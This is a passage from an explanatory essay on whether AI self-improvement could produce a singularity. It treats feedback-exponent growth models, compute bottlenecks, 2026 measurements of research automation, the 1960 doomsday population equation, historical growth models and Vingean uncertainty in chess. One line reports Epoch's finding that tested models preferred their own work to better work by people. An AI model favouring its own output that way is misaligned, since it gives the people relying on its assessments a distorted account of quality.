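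dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β) = cA^(1+ε)

where c = k^λ and ε = λ − β. The number ε is the feedback exponent. It is positive if the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty.

The step E = kA is safest when A measures how efficiently a system of a given ability runs. If each copy needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If A instead measures how capable each system is, the step requires an assumption about how many ordinary researchers a more capable system is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to A, which they call potentially questionable.

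The growth rate is now cA^ε. If ε is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If ε is negative, the software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate. If ε is positive, the rate rises as A rises, and integrating the equation from a starting quality A₀ gives

A^(−ε) = A₀^(−ε) − εct

The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a definite time, when A becomes infinite. This is a finite-time singularity. If g = cA₀^ε is the growth rate at the start, it happens at

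T = 1/(εg)

Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β, whereas Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Under both definitions, the type of growth changes at r = 1. The estimates below give almost the same value for each, 1.386 and 1.39, because β happens to be close to 1. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.5, the ratio would be 1.2 and Ord's exponent would be 1.1.

### Infinity in seventeen months

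Chan and colleagues take their numbers from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated the returns to research in three subfields of AI. The estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε = 0.39. Doubling the software's quality doubles the machine workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or about 2.64. Further improvements also become harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or about 2.01. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 31% with each doubling.

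To get a date, we also need a starting speed. Recent estimates say that software improvements alone halve the computing power needed to train a given system about every 4.5 months. As a continuous growth rate, that is g = ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 per month. The blow-up then comes at

T = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.7 months

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, point out that this calculation uses 4.5 months only as a proxy for the starting rate. Because growth speeds up at once, the first doubling takes 3.9 months. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, the blow-up moves to 19 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the first four take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. The ninth takes about sixteen days and ends some 17 months after the start, when progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at first. Chan and colleagues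 also give a figure of about 17 months, but theirs is the time to reach this tenfold speed, while the software is still finite.

Nobody in this debate offers these figures as a forecast, and Li and colleagues say explicitly that their calculations are not empirical forecasts. The figures count time from the point when AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet do. The equation also leaves out limits on computing power and data, and Chan and colleagues say that it breaks down near the blow-up, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chip speed is limited. Economists have tested equations of this kind on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year.

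The inputs are also uncertain. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, while Ord, following the economist Charles Jones, assumes that λ is at most 1. If λ is lowered to 1 and β stays at 1.01, ε is slightly negative and the blow-up disappears. If both are lowered in proportion, to λ = 1 and β = 0.72, the blow-up returns, at about 23 months. The answer therefore depends on whether the historical data determine β itself or only the ratio of λ to β.

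One possible explanation for the high λ is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better chips. Chan and colleagues say that this would make r look too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, where the loop fades out.

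Li and colleagues show how this uncertainty affects the date. They fitted a probability distribution to one of the intervals, 0.727 to 2.094. Under that distribution, there is a 74% probability that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The long waits come from values of ε just above zero. At ε = 0.1, for instance, the formula gives about 65 months.

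A company could also slow the loop by moving some of its machine researchers to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share changes c in the equation but not ε, so moving half of them would delay the blow-up from 16.7 months to about 44 but not prevent it. To turn the blow-up into exponential growth, the company would have to keep raising the share. Li and colleagues calculate that the share would need to be 47% when the software is ten times better than at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times better.

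### Faster than exponential but never infinite

An equation of the form cA^(1+ε) allows nothing between exponential growth and a blow-up, because any ε above zero, however small, eventually gives infinity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. He considers

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so growth eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A itself only grows exponentially, so it is finite at every date, and so is A. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. The general test is to add up the time each small increase in A takes, all the way to infinity. A finite-time singularity requires a finite total, and here the total is infinite.

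Ord thinks growth like this is possible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's usefulness grows in proportion to the logarithm of the group's size. He later found that Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, had preferred the same equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Hans Moravec because it avoids infinity. Kurzweil did not expect a mathematical singularity, and wrote, "It is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge".

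Growth of this kind would be little more than a curiosity if improvement were continuous. But AI developers improve their systems in steps: they design a system, train it and use it to help design the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, and he proves that growth in steps reaches infinity at a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times must shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
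- The improvements must add up to something unlimited. Ord calls this boundlessness.

Suppose the first generation takes three months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into 30 months, so ability would reach infinity by then even if each generation added only one point. If every generation took three months, only ten would fit into those 30 months, and ten finite improvements can't add up to infinity however large they are. Generations that get shorter can still shrink too slowly. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they get as short as you like, but their total length is unlimited.

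Generation time and doubling time are different, though easy to confuse. If every generation takes three months but each brings a bigger multiplication than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero. Growth is then faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to the research equation. They assume that an improvement helps with research only after a fixed time D, once the company has deployed it. If D is three months, the machine researchers spend the first three months running on software that existed before the start, so there are finitely many of them and they make finite progress. During the next three months they run on the software developed in the first three, so their progress is again finite. The same reasoning applies to every later period, so A never becomes infinite. This holds for any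 fixed delay, even one second, and for any value of r.

The delay prevents a blow-up, but it would make very little difference to anyone living through such growth. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that was a thousand times better than at the start would be a million times better 6.4 months later, and a trillion times better 6.4 months after that. The proof assumes that every improvement is delayed. If some improvements take effect at once, or the delay shrinks fast enough, a blow-up is possible again.

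Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the program that organises its own work in seconds, but such changes soon run out unless the underlying model improves too. Improving the initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI takes over from human researchers, settle into a very fast exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Early measurements would not show what comes later. If growth were 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many economists' models would imply a blow-up, but Ord shows that the same pattern could continue for ever without one.

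His result therefore weakens the case for a finite-time singularity much more than the case for a technological one.

### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

All these equations leave out the computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about half a million tokens on a job of up to eight hours. If AI could match expert researchers while using tokens at the same rate, those chips could run a workforce of about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten. But the number of chips available for experiments would not grow with that workforce.

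In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, firms will use about σ% more computing power per worker. When σ is above 1, millions of machine researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing their experiments better. When it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits useful research effort, however many researchers there are. Growth could then run away only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this unlikely, because if it were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

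They estimated σ from the staff numbers, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two models disagree completely:

| What researchers need | Estimate of σ | What it means for a software-only explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | Possible, if returns to research are high enough |
| Experiments close to the size of the best current models | −0.10 | Blocked, unless ideas get easier to find |

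A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of an experiment at the scale of the best models rose faster than wages as those models grew. The companies bought far more computing power per employee as its relative price fell, which looks like substitution.

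The data are too limited to show which model is right, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had a single report of how much computing power went to research, which put OpenAI's research spending at a third of its training spending in 2024, and they applied that fraction to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate rests on somewhat better data. But if it were correct, the result should have stayed the same after allowing for the size of the best models, and it changed enormously.

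More efficient algorithms would not get around the bottleneck in the second model, because they increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the best models by the same factor. Better predictions from small experiments about what will work in large systems would help. Researchers can already make such predictions to some extent, but Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, since some ideas only show their benefits at full size. The runaway version of the growth law depends on how well small experiments predict large-scale results at least as much as on the exact value of ε.

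Data could become scarce too. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. AI systems can also practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research has many of these, such as testing whether a change to a program makes it run faster. Biology has fewer, so an explosion in AI research might not spread quickly to other sciences.

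### What laboratories and testers measured in 2026

The growth law assumes full automation, so it matters how close AI is to that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

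Agents' success rates vary widely around the average. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development".

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks helps in interpreting the 46%. If we assume, generously, that agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, progress would be about 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). At 90% it would be ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few per cent, so the tasks that AI still fails matter far out of proportion to their share of the work. OpenAI's figure also covers only tasks of a certain length that people chose to hand over, which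 are probably not the hardest ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, set a harder test based on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the group gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for them. Epoch judged the models' work by the standards it applies to its staff. The leading models in October scored 65% on average.

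In November, Kelly Hong repeated the exercise with six newer models and found that none met the standard for an employee on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average of 82%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

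Epoch's staff study AI and don't build it, so these results are little evidence of how well a model can speed up a training run. But all research involves choosing what to try and recognising important results, and these skills are hard to train with automatic grading. If they lag behind the others, they will probably limit how fast the loop can run. However, an 82% score is a reason not to assume that the lag would last long.

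Another popular measure, the length of task that AI can complete, needs more caution. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks this length by the time a human expert would need. Chan and colleagues say that it has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before. Ord warns that such a number could go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, a system might make a mistake every ten hours, then every hundred, then every thousand. If the time between mistakes became infinite, the system would get everything right on the kind of task in the test, but it might still be unable to do other work that people find easy.

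None of these measurements gives λ, β or σ. Li and colleagues note that by mid-August OpenAI was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday, but nobody knows how much research labour an agent's workday is worth. To estimate the exponents, economists would need to know how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this. Ord also wants the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

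## Does the history of human growth point to a singularity?

The data from AI laboratories are too limited to determine the feedback exponent, but human history provides a much longer record of growth that feeds on itself. The human population and the world economy have grown faster and faster over thousands of years. Several researchers have fitted the equation dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), or a similar one, to this record and calculated when A would become infinite. The most famous answer was Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

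### The doomsday equation

The date comes from Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people might be different because they can communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against the hazards of nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. In their equation the growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population. The solution is

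N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite, which they called "doomsday".

They found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted the curve to them. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. Here ε is 1/k, or about 1.01, so each doubling of the population roughly doubled its growth rate.

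When k is this close to 1, the population doubles each time half the remaining years pass. In 1960, 67 years remained, so the next doubling would take about 34. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the doubling time would fall to five years by 2016 and to six months by the end of 2025.

Von Foerster chose the exact day, a Friday the thirteenth that was also his birthday, as a joke. The margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032, and he looked for a date near the middle of it, according to a 1960 *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026).

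Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday using the same equation and the evidence of their own day. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster's team thought it could get within about ten. The error fell much less as a share of the time left, from about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth to about a seventh for Napoleon and von Foerster's team. Li and colleagues prove that something like this is to be expected when improvements arrive at random. In their model, uncertainty about the remaining time stays the same fraction of that time however close the blow-up is, even for someone who knows all the constants.

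### How long the curve held

Demographers objected to the paper from the start, pointing out that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. That is true, but the curve's doubling time stays above nine months until about a year and a half before doomsday, so the objection rules out little besides an infinite population. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

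Dorn was wrong about that. The historian Alan MacEachern says the equation gave fairly accurate figures until about 1993 (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date, the population was higher than the equation predicted.

After that the curve was far too high. It predicted more than 25 billion people by 2020, but the present population is about 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). Even if doomsday moved to the last date in the margin of error and the other constants stayed the same, the curve would still give about 33 billion people today.

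The doubling times show the failure earlier than the totals do. The actual figures here come from United Nations estimates:

| Starting year | Next doubling on the curve | Actual doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 34 years | 39 years (3 billion to 6 billion) |
| 1974 | 27 years | 48 years (4 billion to 8 billion) |
| 2019 | 4 years | About 70 years, if growth stayed at that year's 1% |

Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. But the population was already a little above the equation's curve and still growing quickly, so the slowdown took about thirty years to show in the totals. In 1990, the number of people still fit the equation.

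The cause was a fall in births. Shendruk puts today's global birth rate at roughly half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family, would stop population growth at 1960 death rates. They thought this would take a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", and listed proposals such as legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

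Von Foerster probably did not expect the world to end. The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. The computer scientist Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the aim was to show, tongue in cheek, that a stationary model was hopeless and that people should act before the planet's limits forced a change. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), is less sure what he intended. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character, and his papers show that he got caught up in the confusion himself. He wrote a withering reply to one letter before learning that the letter was a joke.

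### More people, more ideas

The curve fitted two thousand years of data too well to dismiss as a coincidence, and in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large will make twice as many discoveries, and everyone can use a discovery without using it up. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which increased the population rather than making people richer. Population therefore grew in step with technology, and its growth rate was proportional to its size.

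This gives ε = 1, almost exactly the value in the doomsday fit, so it leads to nearly the same date as long as the conditions hold. Kremer tested the idea on estimates covering a million years and found, in Ord's summary, that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time. Kremer also compared societies that were isolated from one another and found that those that started with larger populations had faster technological change. This comparison is better evidence than a close fit to one curve because it offers several separate cases. But larger regions also tend to have more kinds of useful plants and animals, which could explain part of the difference.

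In Kremer's loop, more ideas raise output, higher output leads to more people, and more people produce more ideas. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, dates the end of the link between output and population to around 1880, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. Economic growth then stopped accelerating, as the theory predicts, and its rate has been roughly constant since about 1900. World population growth kept accelerating until the 1960s because death rates were falling quickly in many countries where birth rates were still high.

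### Growth in jumps

Robin Hanson, who had pressed Vinge for a growth rate in 1998, saw the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. His *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) fitted two million years of world output with three such "modes": hunting, farming and industry. According to his Overcoming Bias post *The Great Cycle Rule*, output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand under farming and every fifteen under industry.

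The first change of mode made growth about 250 times faster and the second about 67 times. If the next speedup falls within that range, the world economy will double every 22 to 82 days. Hanson's paper concludes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. His earlier estimate, in a June 1998 message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), allowed for much slower growth, with a doubling time of between one month and four years, starting within about fifty years.

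"Weakly" is the right word, because there have been only two changes of mode to extrapolate from, and the model gives no reason to expect a third except that there were two before. The doomsday equation's smooth hyperbola predicts that growth should have kept accelerating through the twentieth century, whereas Hanson's model predicts steady growth until a sudden jump. Growth was roughly constant for a century, which fits Hanson's model and is a serious problem for the hyperbola, but we would also see this if no further jump were coming.

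### Random shocks and a median of 2047

Both approaches treat history as if it had to happen the way it did. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) adds chance. In its model, the growth rate of world output depends on the level of output, plus a constant and a random shock at every moment. For instance, an epidemic could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The model therefore gives many possible histories and a probability for each range of outcomes, much as models of share prices do.

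Roodman fitted a growth model that includes randomness to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. His preferred value of the exponent ε is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, which is a very good fit. The model puts the probability that output never explodes at about 10⁻⁶⁹ and the median date of the explosion at 2047, although Roodman had hoped that randomness might make an explosion avoidable.

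That tiny probability assumes that the model is right, and there is already a sign that it isn't. If we leave out the shocks and the constant, the formula T = 1/(εg) implies that output would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 to reach infinity in 2047. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is an average of about 3.7% a year. With that rate, the formula gives a date of about 2069 instead.

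Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output either, because he says it would violate the laws of physics. He takes the result as a hint that output may increase greatly, with AI as the most plausible cause, or that it may collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. More broadly, he concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He also points out that standard economic models produce steady growth only when economists assume it, whereas acceleration follows easily once technology, labour and capital can all feed back into growth.

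The ancient data are a weakness in all of this work. Nobody counted the world's people or measured their income in 5000 BCE. Hanson writes in his notes on the growth-modes paper that the economist Brad De Long made a series reaching back a million years by joining figures for world output to older figures for population. The early part therefore depends heavily on population estimates, so a good fit to ancient output doesn't independently confirm a good fit to ancient population. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, apparently Roodman, concedes that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate. He adds that every curve fits if a modeller simply draws it and calls the rest error.

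### Nordhaus's tests

Modern economic statistics are much better, and the economist William Nordhaus (2017) used them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* to look for signs of a singularity, which he defined as economic growth above 20% a year. He reasons that as computing keeps getting cheaper, the outcome depends on how easily firms can use it in place of workers and other inputs. If they can do so easily, so that the elasticity of substitution is above 1, computing takes over a growing share of production and growth speeds up. If they can't, the inputs that improve slowly limit growth in the rest of the economy.

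In one simulation he fixed the supply of labour, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth went off the chart after about 70 years. Wages also soared, even though workers' share of total income shrank towards zero. Nordhaus then listed what the statistics should show if the real economy were on this path, and compared this with American data up to about 2014:

| If a singularity is approaching | What Nordhaus found | Result |
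|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly from 1960 and then levelled off | Negative |
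| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Rising, mainly through intellectual property, while the share of computers fell | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Unmeasured gains from computing show up as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods whose prices fall quickly. They weren't, and the effect on growth was tiny, at about −0.1% a year.

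The results were good evidence that ordinary computing had not set off explosive growth by 2014. The waiting times are much less reliable. Nordhaus got them by extending recent trends until the share reached 80%, the level at which growth in his simulation passes 20% a year. He calls this exercise primitive in the case of capital's share of income. If growth were accelerating, the shares would probably accelerate too, and the wait would be shorter.

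The tests also concern a different process from the one Good described. In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson points out that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model describes cheap computing spreading through the economy, and nothing in it gets better at research. The six measures change only after the economy does, unlike interest rates, which partly reflect what investors expect. AI systems could therefore improve one another for some time inside a few laboratories before any of the measures moved.

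The second test has since received the most attention. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared two descriptions of productivity across many countries and periods. The usual description has productivity rising by a constant percentage each year, and the other has it rising by a constant amount. If productivity rises by a constant amount, going from 100 to 102 in one year means later going from 200 to 202, which is half the growth rate. They found strong evidence for constant amounts, even when they gave that description a low prior. This corresponds to ε = −1 in the growth law, whereas two thousand years of population figures gave ε = +1.

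### When the mechanism changes

Those two exponents differ so much because they describe different growth processes. Until the nineteenth century, a richer world produced more people, and more people produced more ideas. This is no longer true in the modern economies that Jones and colleagues studied. Fitting both periods together gives an exponent that describes neither period accurately.

The doomsday curve fit past population growth well, but that fit didn't show when the causes of growth would change. In 1960 the curve implied growth of just under 1.5% a year. A forecast that ignored the acceleration and held that rate constant would have predicted about 8 billion people for 2026, which is nearly right. This was partly luck, because actual growth first rose above that rate and then fell below it, but the simpler forecast was still more accurate than the doomsday curve, which had two thousand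 years of evidence behind it. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Slashdot's report, calls the equation's failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating "from historically exceptional circumstances".

Ord argues that a hyperbola can be a good model if it fits some period of growth better than an exponential does and explains why growth is speeding up. Kremer's version meets both conditions for most of human history. It also specifies the links in the feedback loop, so we can check whether each one still holds. No one could tell from the doomsday equation alone that falling birth rates would matter so much.

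AI could restore the link between output and the number of minds at work. A company that earns more money can buy more chips and run more machine researchers on them, without waiting twenty years for a child to grow up. If those researchers produced enough new ideas, growth in output and growth in the number of minds would again feed each other, as they did before 1880. The historical record makes this more believable, because it shows that such a loop has worked before and that growth rates can change enormously. But we can't use the record to predict when a new loop would start, because that depends on how much research a chip can do and how quickly ideas become harder to find, and historical population estimates don't measure either.

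## Can we predict what a smarter mind will do?

Even if we knew exactly when a new growth loop would start, we would not know what the minds driving it would do. Vinge's boldest claim was that nobody can know this in advance. The usual argument for it is that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as it does by making those moves. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* applies this argument to a superintelligence, which only another superintelligence could always predict. In its strong form, the claim is that the future beyond a superintelligence is therefore completely unpredictable.

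The part about chess is sound and is known as Vinge's Principle. The article *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI, limits it to domains too complicated for perfect play. Noughts and crosses is too simple, because most adults can learn to play it perfectly, and then even a superhuman opponent can only draw against them.

A reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program on paper. That is right in principle, but Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Anyone who finished would also have a move as good as Deep Blue's, so the example is consistent with the rule that anyone who can predict the moves can play them. Vinge's Principle is about what people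 can predict in their heads in the time they have.

The weak step is the last one, which goes from not knowing the moves to not knowing anything about the future.

### Kasparov and Mr. G

Yudkowsky attacked this step in two short essays. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their play apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both men, the one that looks best to him. His belief still lets him predict that Kasparov will win the game rather than draw or lose. The more strongly he believes Kasparov is better, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win, and the more a Kasparov loss would count against his belief.

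People could test their beliefs about Deep Blue in the same way. It lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in 1997 (*On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, 2026). Anyone who thought it was the better player in 1996 would have predicted a win and been wrong. The 1997 result is only weak evidence that it had become the better player, because the margin was one point over six games, and in 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with another program, Deep Junior.

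Forecasts become much safer as the gap in ability widens. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess without studying any human games. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters work together against AlphaZero, playing one move a day. The writer would bet their life savings that the program would win a hundred games before the grandmasters won one, and making that bet doesn't require knowing any of the moves.

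In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the car will go at each junction, but you are confident that it will reach the airport, and you would be just as confident if the drive had started from a different house. You only need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

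*Expected Creative Surprises*, the second essay, describes this as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Yudkowsky and others later used the term Vingean uncertainty for being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident of the result. The more confident we are in a chess program's strength, for example, the surer we are that it will win and the less sure we are of its next move.

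This reply could easily become circular. If "smarter" only means "better at getting what it wants", then the prediction that the smarter player will get what it wants is true by definition. The belief about Kasparov avoids this because the evidence for his strength comes from other games. A similar forecast about a superintelligence would need evidence from things it had already done.

### RandomBlue

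Another of Yudkowsky's thought experiments makes the reply more precise. Suppose Deep Blue is playing White in a chess game, and you know the rules but little else. White has exactly 20 legal first moves, so you give each a probability of 5%. This forecast is certain to be well calibrated, meaning that the things you call 5% likely will happen 5% of the time, because exactly one of the 20 moves must occur. In every later position, you again divide the probability equally among the legal moves.

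Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you gave for Deep Blue. Your forecasts might look like this:

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Each possible first move | 5% | 5% |
| Each move in a later position with 25 legal moves | 4% | 4% |
| It beats you | 99% | 1% |

Suppose you can't see which of the two players is playing, and you think each is equally likely. By your own forecasts, every move has a likelihood ratio of 1, so watching the moves should not change your estimate. But a win for the hidden player has a likelihood ratio of 99, which would make you 99% sure that it was Deep Blue. This is odd, because the moves determine who wins.

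The example also works if the forecaster plays better than a beginner. A better player would give bad moves a low probability but would still misjudge some of them. Suppose that in each position the forecaster gives a total probability of 3% to moves that needlessly lose a queen. Deep Blue would hardly ever make such a move, but RandomBlue would have about a 70% chance of making at least one over forty moves. If the forecaster were as good as Deep Blue and knew exactly what it would play, RandomBlue would play the same moves.

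You would also react differently to surprises. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought was poor, you should mostly conclude that its search found something you missed and raise your estimate of its chances, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

This inference sometimes fails, because a strong program can blunder too. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses the match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky wrote it after the second game and focused on how AlphaGo won games that had looked evenly matched to human players. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated the post. Before treating a strange move as brilliant, we need to know how reliable the player is in that kind of position.

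RandomBlue also shows that calibration is a weak test of a forecast. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) gives an example from insurance, in which a model assigns each of four homes a 5% risk of damage but attributes nearly all of the first home's risk to earthquakes, the second's to wind, the third's to fire and the fourth's to water. Over several hundred homes these errors might average out, and the model might do well even though its forecast for any one home was absurd. The writer's statistical model of chess moves had begun to fail in a similar way, concentrating probability on some moves and giving others almost none.

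### Why the forecasts can differ

The forecasts in the table contradict each other. To find the probability of a complete game, you multiply the probabilities of its moves, each one given the moves before it:

P(game) = P(move 1) × P(move 2 | move 1) × P(move 3 | moves 1 and 2) × …

The probability that White wins is the sum of P(game) over every possible game that White wins. Your forecasts for each move are the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, and we can assume you would reply to the same moves in the same way. Every game therefore has the same probability with either player, so the probability of a win can't be 99% for one and 1% for the other.

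A much smaller game shows how to correct the mistake. Suppose a player presses two buttons in a row, each time choosing red or blue, and wins only with red followed by blue. If you give each choice 50%, the chance of a win is 25%. If you are also 99% sure that an expert will win, your beliefs are inconsistent. To fix them, you have to predict the expert's moves, by raising the probability of red on the first press, and of blue after it, to at least 99%.

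An ideal Bayesian reasoner, an imagined mind that can calculate everything its beliefs imply, would make the same correction in chess. It would see which moves led to wins and shift its forecasts for Deep Blue towards them. People can't, because there are too many possible games. With 20 choices at every turn and 40 turns for each player, there are 20⁸⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁰⁴. So in practice we can reasonably hold both forecasts, using our knowledge of Deep Blue's strength to predict the result without working out what that strength implies for each move.

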